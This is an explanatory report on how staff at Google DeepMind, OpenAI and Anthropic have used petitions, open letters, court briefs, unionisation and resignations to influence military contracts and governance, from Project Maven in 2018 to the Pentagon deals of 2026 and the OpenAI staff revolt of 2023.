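# Employee activism, union recognition and whistleblower rights at frontier AI labs

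## How AI lab staff try to influence their employers

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Since at least 2018, employees of these companies have tried to influence what their employers build and who may use it, most often over military and surveillance contracts. They have signed petitions, resigned, and taken their complaints to regulators and the press. In 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters asked the company to recognise a union, which would be the first at a frontier lab.

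### Who works at the labs, and why few of them join unions

Most of the staff in these disputes are research scientists and engineers, and many of them do work with no direct connection to weapons. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, had spent three years using machine learning to route power through electrical grids, according to the newsletter HR NEWS. But a general-purpose model can be supplied to any customer, so an engineer who improves Gemini, Google's main family of models, improves it for armed forces too, and may never learn how they use it.

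In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations were union members in 2025, compared with 5.9% of private-sector employees and 10.0% of all employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The 3.7% figure covers programmers and analysts at every kind of employer, so it is only a rough guide to the AI labs.

High pay is the usual explanation for why few programmers join unions. The median full-time worker in computing occupations earned $2,015 a week in 2025, compared with $1,204 for all full-time workers. Union members earn more than non-members across the economy, but in computing they earn less, $1,665 a week to non-members' $2,045. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that its comparisons do not control for many factors that affect earnings, so the gap is not evidence that unions lower programmers' pay. Still, programmers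 deciding whether to join a union see no obvious pay advantage.

Share ownership matters too, because an employee who owns part of the company gains when it wins a large contract, even one the employee dislikes. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) traces the industry's habit of paying staff partly in stock to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. A researcher with rare skills can also bargain alone or leave for a competitor. This makes a union look unnecessary, though it would also make one strong. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that the company could not easily replace them and worried a good deal about losing them.

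### Three routes, and what each can compel

Informal pressure covers petitions, open letters, protests and resignations, none of which legally obliges the employer to change course. When these methods work, it is because continuing a project would hurt the employer's reputation, make recruitment harder or take up too much management time. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports one DeepMind researcher as saying that staff leverage had never been very direct, and consisted of pointing out a problem and making the project harder to continue until it was no longer worth it.

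Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union to reach an agreement that covers a group of workers. It requires recognition, meaning that the employer accepts the union as the body it bargains with, either voluntarily or because the law compels it. The workers the union bargains for, who also vote on recognition, are called the bargaining unit. At DeepMind, this would be about 1,200 people in London. In Britain, a public body called the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can impose recognition on an unwilling employer. The employer must then negotiate on a short list of subjects, but it doesn't have to agree to anything. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. A union can ask to discuss subjects beyond those the law lists, and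 an employer can agree to do so.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A report that meets a statute's conditions is a protected disclosure, and the law forbids retaliation against the person who made it. Retaliating can cost the employer money, and the report may bring in a regulator, but the statute gives the employee no power to stop a project. Employees who object to military work may also have no wrongdoing to report under the statute, because a contract they consider immoral can be lawful.

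### Project Maven

Staff in later campaigns look back to one at Google in 2018, which used only informal pressure. Under Project Maven, the US Department of Defense hired Google to use machine learning to identify and classify objects in images (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, 2026). The images were footage from military drones. In April 2018 staff petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and more than 4,000 signed (Digital Trends, *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*).

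Reports differ on how many people resigned. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) put the number at "dozens" in the month after the petition. Eight years later, Nolan put it at "several" in the same magazine, Fortune.

In early June 2018 Google said that it would not renew the contract, but it did not cancel the existing term. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* dates the company's withdrawal to 2019, which fits with Google letting that term run out.

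Days after the announcement, on June 7, Pichai published a set of AI principles. They included four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, which City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* listed:

- technologies that do harm on the whole, or probably would
- weapons, and any other product whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
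- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The pledge did not rule out all military work. Pichai wrote at the time that Google would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018). The words "principal purpose" were also open to dispute, since cloud services and language models have no single purpose, and customers may use them in ways their makers never planned.

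The petitioners got the decision they wanted and a written policy, but management had granted both and could withdraw either without asking anyone. The programme also continued after Google left. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon, ignoring protest* reports that Palantir, a US data-analysis company, now sells Maven, and that the military has used it to select targets in the Iran war with support from Anthropic's Claude model.

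### DeepMind's promises and Project Nimbus

DeepMind staff could point to an older promise. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the sale agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes," according to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and still the chief executive. Alex Turner, who quotes Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, was a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026 and is a party to the dispute. Turner adds that in 2018 the company also publicly pledged to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

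The first test of those promises was Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon jointly signed in 2021 to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Staff protested it with sit-ins at Google's US offices in 2024, and it remains one of the main grievances at DeepMind in London. Outsiders know about it largely from a few leaked or published documents, which HR NEWS has gone through one by one.

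In 2024, TIME magazine saw a draft contract in which Google charged the Israeli defence ministry over $1 million for consulting. The work was meant to enlarge the ministry's "landing zone", its own secure gateway to Google's cloud. The draft was unsigned and did not specify what military applications, if any, the ministry ran there. TIME wrote that it had no evidence of the technology being used for targeting. The Intercept obtained an Israeli procurement document that lists two state-owned arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, among the bodies that must buy any cloud services from Google and Amazon unless a government committee exempts them. A tender document shows that adjusted terms govern the contract instead of Google's standard terms of service. Israel's finance ministry has declined to share the adjusted terms. Before the bid, a Google lawyer warned colleagues in an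 email that the company would have "almost no ability to sue" over permitted uses.

The contract papers show that the defence ministry was a customer, or was about to become a larger one, and that Google gave up much of its usual control, but they do not show what the Israeli military did with the service. *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian article from tportal that draws on the Guardian, reports that Israeli officials have credited Google's cloud with great feats in combat in Gaza. This is better evidence of battlefield use than the contract papers provide, but it does not identify the applications.

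Liguori called Google "complicit in a genocide", and a DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that the company's models were already aiding one. The employee said DeepMind's leaders had repeatedly told staff that their work serves only administrative purposes in Israel, but that even this would make the killing cheaper and faster. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, which a United Nations commission of inquiry has made, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians. Liguori says she knows "for sure" that Gemini has been used in war, but concedes that critics have no exact list of the applications. Public evidence of military access to Google's services is strong, but a link between a DeepMind model and particular deaths is an allegation.

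### The end of the weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the 2018 principles with a version that doesn't list applications the company will not pursue. This removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. The announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, mentions neither subject. Hassabis, who co-wrote it, said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner finds impossible to reconcile with the text.

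Google justified dropping its fixed exclusions by saying that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks companies could rely on. Its post also described a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". Google argued that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In place of the exclusions, Google promised to weigh each piece of work, asking whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would also consider whether a job needed custom research or used technology already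 widely available.

The argument about democracies is serious, and some staff accept it. Liguori told The Intercept that many colleagues believe the West must defend itself against Russia and China. But the change removes a fixed exclusion that anyone inside the company could check a project against and cite in an objection. Whether a project is acceptable now depends on how Google's management weighs its benefits and risks.

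The labs' defence work grew quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) contains details from more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept sued to obtain. The Next Web reported that Google also put Gemini on the unclassified systems of three million Pentagon personnel. But Google dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review.

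### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the labs to accept "any lawful use" terms, under which the supplier sets no limits beyond the law on how a government customer uses a model. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted every lawful use open to it. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards called "rushed", as Lawfare recounts. Anthropic sued. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California had found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation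 for the company's speech. In September a divided federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

### Google's agreement of April 2026

Google at first proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic surveillance, and out of autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026). On April 27, 2026, the company signed an amended contract opening its models to classified work. Hundreds of its employees sent CEO Sundar Pichai a letter of protest the same day.

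Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the text of their agreement. The known wording comes from The Information, a technology news outlet that cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed the main terms. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The parties also agree that two uses, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", are not what the system is meant for, and that it "should not be used for" them. Another clause, which The Jerusalem Post quoted from the same report, denies Google "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

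If the report is accurate, the binding terms favour the government. Google must adjust the filters, and under the last clause it has no right to a say in lawful operations. The sentence on surveillance and weapons is weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that "should not be used for" carries no legal weight, so such use would be unwelcome but not a breach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The only firm limit left is the law, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found Congress far from passing any rules on military AI.

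OpenAI appears to have kept more control over its safety mechanisms than Google. It says it retains "full discretion" over them, whereas Google agreed to change its own on request. Biddle found a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract and no such section in the earlier Google papers. Google's classified terms could include one, but the government had not released them as of September 2026.

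A Google spokesperson defended the deal, saying that giving the Pentagon access to the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson added that Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to belong to a broad group of AI and cloud companies doing such work (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

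In 2018, staff protest was enough to end a contract. A Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that this had become harder as automation cut headcounts across the industry, and others who spoke to the magazine blamed layoffs and cost-cutting. DeepMind may be a partial exception, since Steinhorn says it has laid off nobody in years. Its London organisers still concluded that they needed more than petitions. When they requested union recognition in May 2026, they also demanded that Google restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics oversight body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

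## Petitions, open letters and court briefs

Letters and petitions are the most common form of protest over ethics at technology companies. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted 150 collective actions from an archive of news reports, of which 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. A few employees can put a petition together in a day or two, without a union or a work stoppage. In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI organized several petitions against the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, but both companies accepted the terms.

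### How staff make a petition

A narrow demand attracts more signers and is easier for management to grant, but it leaves out things that many signers want. In February 2026, Google staff asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose any deal that allowed surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight. The New York Times found a footnote explaining that many signers objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but had left this out to improve their chances. Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who organised the petition, regrets that choice and now thinks the signers conceded something before any negotiation had begun.

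The organisers of an April letter instead asked Google to refuse all classified work. Classified systems run on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems. Google therefore cannot see what users ask a model or what they do with the answers, so the signers argued that it could not enforce narrower limits (The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). Turner thought refusing all classified work was the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit.

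Recruiting starts on the company's own chat systems. Turner posted a call to "stand strong with Anthropic" in DeepMind's current-events channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then messaged them privately to ask for signatures because he understood that Google discouraged organising through large channels. Employees also have fewer places to post than they once did. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told a reporter with the same surname that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

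Jane McAlevey, an American labour organiser whose methods Boag and colleagues apply to technology workers, would call Turner's approach mobilising, which means gathering people who already agree. She thinks only organising, which means winning over people who don't yet agree, mostly in one-to-one conversations, builds enough support to win a hard fight. Organising takes months, however, and Turner thought he might have only a few days.

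A public letter has little influence if anyone can sign it, so organisers check that each signer works at the company. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter to the leaders of Google and OpenAI, described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company or political group. They verified every signature but let people keep their names off the published list (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). About half the early signers withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A third of the April letter's signers also did so, for fear of retaliation. More people sign when they can stay anonymous, but management cannot tell whether the anonymous signers include anyone it would struggle to replace.

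Organisers can deliver a petition privately or publicly. Turner asked signers not to share the petition to Dean outside the company, although the press soon learned of it. The April organisers gave their letter to a news agency on the day they sent it to Sundar Pichai (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). An executive can act on a private letter without appearing to give in, while a public letter also reaches customers, politicians and potential recruits, who may matter more to the company than the signers do.

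Management doesn't have to reply to petitions or open letters. In 2018 Google's executives debated Project Maven in front of the staff with some of the employees who wrote the petition, but the debate did not calm the staff. In 2026 Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that management had never clearly told staff about the new Pentagon contract, and that some colleagues had not heard of the April letter. Staff also know they can be fired for protesting, because Google fired 50 employees in April 2024 after protests over its ties to Israel (Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*).

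### The letters of February 2026

The Pentagon had given Anthropic until Friday, February 27 to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner posted his message the day before the deadline, and by his count the petition to Dean drew about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff within a day or two. The New York Times reported "more than 100", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The lower number is probably from an earlier count, since the same article describes the open letter as it stood around Thursday night, when Turner was still collecting names. The Next Web also mentions an internal letter from over 100 DeepMind employees against using the lab's models for weapons, which may be a loose description of the same petition.

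"We Will Not Be Divided" circulated in the same days. Its signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while neither knew where the other stood. They asked the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". News reports gave very different signature totals because they used counts from different dates. The February 28 count comes from a blog post, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the March 10 count comes from Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

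| Date of count | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 | Axios |
| Undated, slightly later | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 | The Decoder |
| Undated, later again | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 | Engadget |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 | Mr Branding |
| March 10 | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |
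| Late April, looking back | about 800 | about 100 | about 900 | The Next Web |

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on February 27. The letter was meant to prevent either company from making such an agreement, and more than 200 people signed it after the announcement.

The signers were a small share of each company's workforce. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed nearly 200,000 people, so the 800 signers there were about 0.4%. Most Alphabet employees don't build AI models, though, so the share among those who do must be higher. The 100 signers at OpenAI were at least 1% of a workforce that Axios put at fewer than 10,000. Some of the employees who didn't sign supported military work, but others were afraid to sign or never saw the letter.

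### The court brief and the April letter

On March 9 Anthropic sued the government for designating it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief supporting Anthropic. Such briefs let people outside a case present arguments to the judge, and almost anyone can file one, as Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* explains. The signers, acting in a personal capacity, defended Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and warned that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness in AI.

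Dean's name drew attention because he is one of Google's most senior executives and co-leads the Gemini project. A plaintiff's business rivals rarely support it in court. Former military officers, free-speech advocates and legal scholars also filed briefs, most of them for Anthropic (Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*). A California court later ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations, but nothing public shows that the employees' brief was decisive.

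The letter to Pichai followed on April 27, when Google's own contract was nearly settled, and Google signed the contract that day. The Next Web counted more than 580 signers of the letter, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number above 600. A week later a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had reached about a thousand, but no second source confirms this. If that figure is right, several hundred people added their names after Google had signed the contract.

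In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signers and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Nobody risked a job by signing it. The laboratories' leaders made similar appeals in September and at the end of November. An Axios article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), found that these appeals had so far produced a voluntary accord with the White House and no new laws.

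### Alex Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

Turner began in January with a different set of contracts. Officers of the Department of Homeland Security had shot and killed two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's agencies. He decided against a petition because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He reasoned that the company could cope with losing 100 research engineers but not a few people who were hard to replace. Dean, who had publicly criticised immigration enforcement, seemed the best prospect.

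He wrote to Dean in early February. According to Turner, Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian. None of the three answered, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March.

By then, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic had changed the campaign's aim to stopping Google from accepting the same terms. Turner meant the petition to show Dean that DeepMind's staff would back him if he confronted Pichai. He also got assurances from several senior employees that they would join in if Dean acted first. Turner deliberately built the plan around one person because the company could break up a group of senior staff who threatened to leave together by offering some of them large bonuses to stay.

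Turner also looked for allies outside Google. At a conference in Paris he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, to speak up for Anthropic. Russell told the audience that the association running the event would probably poll its members on a statement. Turner says the poll never took place.

In March Turner recruited Dean to sign the court brief, along with, by his own count, eight of its 18 signers from DeepMind. Senior managers assured him that leadership would never accept an "any lawful use" contract, but he circulated a memo arguing that it would. He sent other memos urging Google's lawyers to file a company brief. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

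Turner brought a 25-page proposal for contract limits and internal oversight to the lunch on March 17, and suggested that Dean lead the review body it described. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner discloses nothing else about the conversation. On April 1 he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but warned that he would wait months for an answer. On April 27 he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

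Other sources support the outline of this story. The New York Times reported the petition, and Dean's name is on a public court filing. When the contract became known, Turner wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Turner is the only source for the emails, the managers' assurances and the fate of the proposal. He declined to quote private messages without permission, and told readers to discount his summaries because they cannot check them.

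He also believes that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would probably have won at least one binding limit in the contract. This is a guess, since Dean may have pressed Pichai hard in private and failed, and neither man has described what they said to each other.

### What the signatures changed

After signing, Altman apologised for a deal that he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's terms seemed to include a contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undo the guarantee. Staff dissent was one source of pressure on Altman, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and a senior employee had resigned, so it is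 impossible to tell how much the letter contributed.

The best evidence that activism at Google had influence comes from the Pentagon, its customer. On March 18 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. A former official told the newspaper that the court brief had added to the worry that Google might agree to broad terms and then back out again. Turner takes this as a sign that the campaign, and especially Dean's signature, made the Pentagon more wary.

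The report makes it likely that officials had the protests in mind, but it relies on unnamed people. An official who wants firmer commitments from a supplier has a reason to tell the press that the supplier looks unreliable. The report also describes hesitation at the Pentagon, but the signers wanted Google to hesitate, and Google signed less than six weeks later. The protests may even have made the terms stricter. A customer who fears that a supplier will walk away has good reason to insist on a clause denying the supplier any veto. Google's contract reportedly contains such a clause, though nobody has reported how it got there.

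The 2026 letters played no part in Google's decision to leave the drone-swarm contest, because Google withdrew on February 11, two weeks before the first letter. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The ethics review that preceded the withdrawal may have been partly a result of the 2018 protests.

It is much harder to tell from the dates whether staff pressure affected the contract itself. Its non-binding sentence on surveillance and autonomous weapons could reflect that pressure, ordinary legal caution or a wish to avoid bad publicity. Only records of discussions among Google's executives would show which, and the company has released none.

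### Why 2018 ended differently

When Pichai received the April 2026 letter, it had less than a sixth as many signatures as the 2018 petition against Project Maven. The earlier campaign also had the support of a refusal to work, which was stronger than signatures. Google needed an air-gapped system to compete for secure government work, and the engineers it assigned to build one, whom coworkers called the "Group of Nine", refused. Boag and colleagues write that they were so influential that Google did not want to alienate or bypass them. The 2018 campaign is therefore a misleading test of what a petition can do by itself.

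The contract was also small, at about $9 million. McAlevey's rule, which Boag and colleagues adopt, is that "high concession costs require high power", and dropping Maven cost Google fairly little. That October, Google gave up a chance at a much larger deal when it withdrew from the contest for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its new AI principles (Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). But it might not have won, and withdrawing from a bid is easier than giving up revenue.

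The Pentagon had willing alternatives to Google in 2018, as it does now, although many accounts stress competitors' current willingness to sign. After Google announced its withdrawal from Maven, more than a dozen large defence firms approached officials to offer their help (Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*). OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have since accepted terms similar to Google's, so a refusal by Google would not have deprived the Pentagon of AI. The rivals' signatures mattered because they let Google present its contract as normal for the industry.

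Politics had changed more. In 2018 Google could leave a Pentagon project without government penalty. In 2026 the Pentagon was arguing that companies should not dictate how it used their products in wartime, and it had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for trying to do so. Turner points out that Google also faced government antitrust cases and sold the government much besides AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) described defence AI as "immaterial" to Alphabet, and noted that Google has the cash to absorb bigger setbacks than OpenAI or Anthropic. Google could therefore have done without the contract's revenue, but it could also withstand a staff revolt.

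The weaker job market probably discouraged some people from signing. It explains less about DeepMind, whose researchers remain hard to replace, and secrecy and timing may have mattered more there. The Maven petitioners objected to an existing contract that was due for renewal, so they had months to act and Google could easily end the work by not renewing. In 2026 staff had to stop a deal without knowing when it would be signed.

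The threat of punishment seems the most important of these differences, because it changed the consequences Google would face for refusing, whatever its employees did. This is a judgement, since there are only two cases to compare and they differ in many ways.

### Research on which campaigns succeed

Some observers think staff pressure works well. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls the record of holding these companies to account "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved. He thinks this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing talent. His claim covers journalists and outside advocates as well as employees, and he doesn't count successes and failures.

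Academic researchers have not produced one either. Boag and colleagues took their 150 actions from the online archive Collective Action in Tech, using entries up to 2021 that its editors had tagged "ethics". The archive relies mainly on English-language news and covers office staff more fully than warehouse or gig workers. The researchers classified the actions by type but did not rate their outcomes. They then studied three campaigns in depth, choosing only successful ones, so they cannot say whether failed campaigns used the same methods.

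It is hard to isolate the effect of a letter. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Amazon did not act on the letter at the time. It suspended those sales two years later, after academics had found racial bias in such systems, civil rights groups had campaigned against them, and millions of people had marched over the police murder of George Floyd. The letter may have contributed to that decision.

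Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025 and found 153. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions made up 22% each, and lawsuits 16%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla writes that successes have become rarer, and blames retaliation and new clauses that stop companies from cancelling contracts under staff pressure. But he did not measure success across the sample. His ratings of each tactic's impact are the opinions of a handful of current and former employees who had taken part in such actions. The newspaper search also missed many actions, since only about 40% of the actions overlapped with those in Collective Action in Tech.

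An earlier study, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), describes a mixed record from a few prominent cases. It quotes two Google employees who, only months after the Maven victory, were circulating a letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. They complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and could not be the company's only safeguard.

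Petitions may matter most as a step towards labour organising. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a technology company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They argue that employees who campaign together over the social effects of their work come to trust one another and clash with management, and some then turn to labour organising. The finding is statistical and cannot show that any particular petition led to a union, but DeepMind's London staff moved from social activism to labour organising in much the same way.

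## Resignations and strikes

Management can ignore a petition with little consequence, but a lab can't build its next model without skilled staff, who can withhold their work by resigning or striking. How much this worries management depends on which staff are involved, how quickly the lab can replace them, and whether the threat is credible.

In 2024 Google licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.ai for a reported $2.7 billion, in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left after helping to build one of Google's first chatbots. Shazeer left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. Within 48 hours John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, announced that he was leaving Google for Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026)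 attributes the fall to the two departures, though a one-day fall can have several causes.

Few individual employees are worth that much, but a whole office may still be hard to replace. Steinhorn notes that a new researcher's training may be out of date by the time it ends because models change so quickly.

### OpenAI, November 2023

In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together, and they won. On Friday, November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to be "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, quit that evening (Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). Altman met the board at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, but the directors gave the job to Emmett Shear, a co-founder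 of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, with Brockman and other departing colleagues (The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*).

An open letter began circulating among OpenAI's staff on Monday. Its signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman unless the remaining directors reinstated him and stepped down. They said Microsoft had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (about 97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). According to the letter, OpenAI's remaining executives had recommended that the board resign, and the board had replied that allowing the company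 to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Research scientist Noam Brown, who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The board held out through Monday and reinstated Altman late on Tuesday. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, explained the reversal in testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees’ threats" to leave together, and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (California Insider). Investors were also pressing the board, so pressure from staff was not the only cause. But Toner was one of the people the letter was meant to persuade, so her testimony is the best evidence that it worked.

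The same trial showed that Microsoft had set up a subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal, ready to employ Altman and Brockman and to take over the equity stakes of any employees who followed them (Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*). Nadella testified that Microsoft had estimated the cost at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. He feared a mass departure from OpenAI and wanted to keep the two men from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI (Courthouse News).

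OpenAI's staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt (relayed the next day in Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing*, 2023). The sale was set to proceed again as soon as Altman returned, and could reach or exceed $1 billion (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

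Many of the signers may never have intended to leave. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and another person told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake (DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*). Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, says that most staff did not want to work at Microsoft and that some felt pressured to sign. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but they are consistent with the letter, which said only that signers "may" leave. The board still could not safely test the threat, because OpenAI would have lost almost half its staff if even half of the signers had meant it.

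### Why those conditions are rare

At OpenAI, the staff's demand served their own financial interests, so even an employee who only wanted to sell shares had a good reason to sign. By contrast, staff who ask a company to refuse a military contract are asking it to give up revenue, and those who own stock may lose a little if they succeed.

The signers also had other jobs available. Microsoft offered to hire everyone, and other companies were recruiting too, including Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, approached them himself (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Nobody has made such an offer to DeepMind's staff. Most of Google's rivals have accepted "any lawful use" terms, which limits the options of a researcher who objects to them. Anthropic has not accepted them, but it can hire only some of the people who might want to leave.

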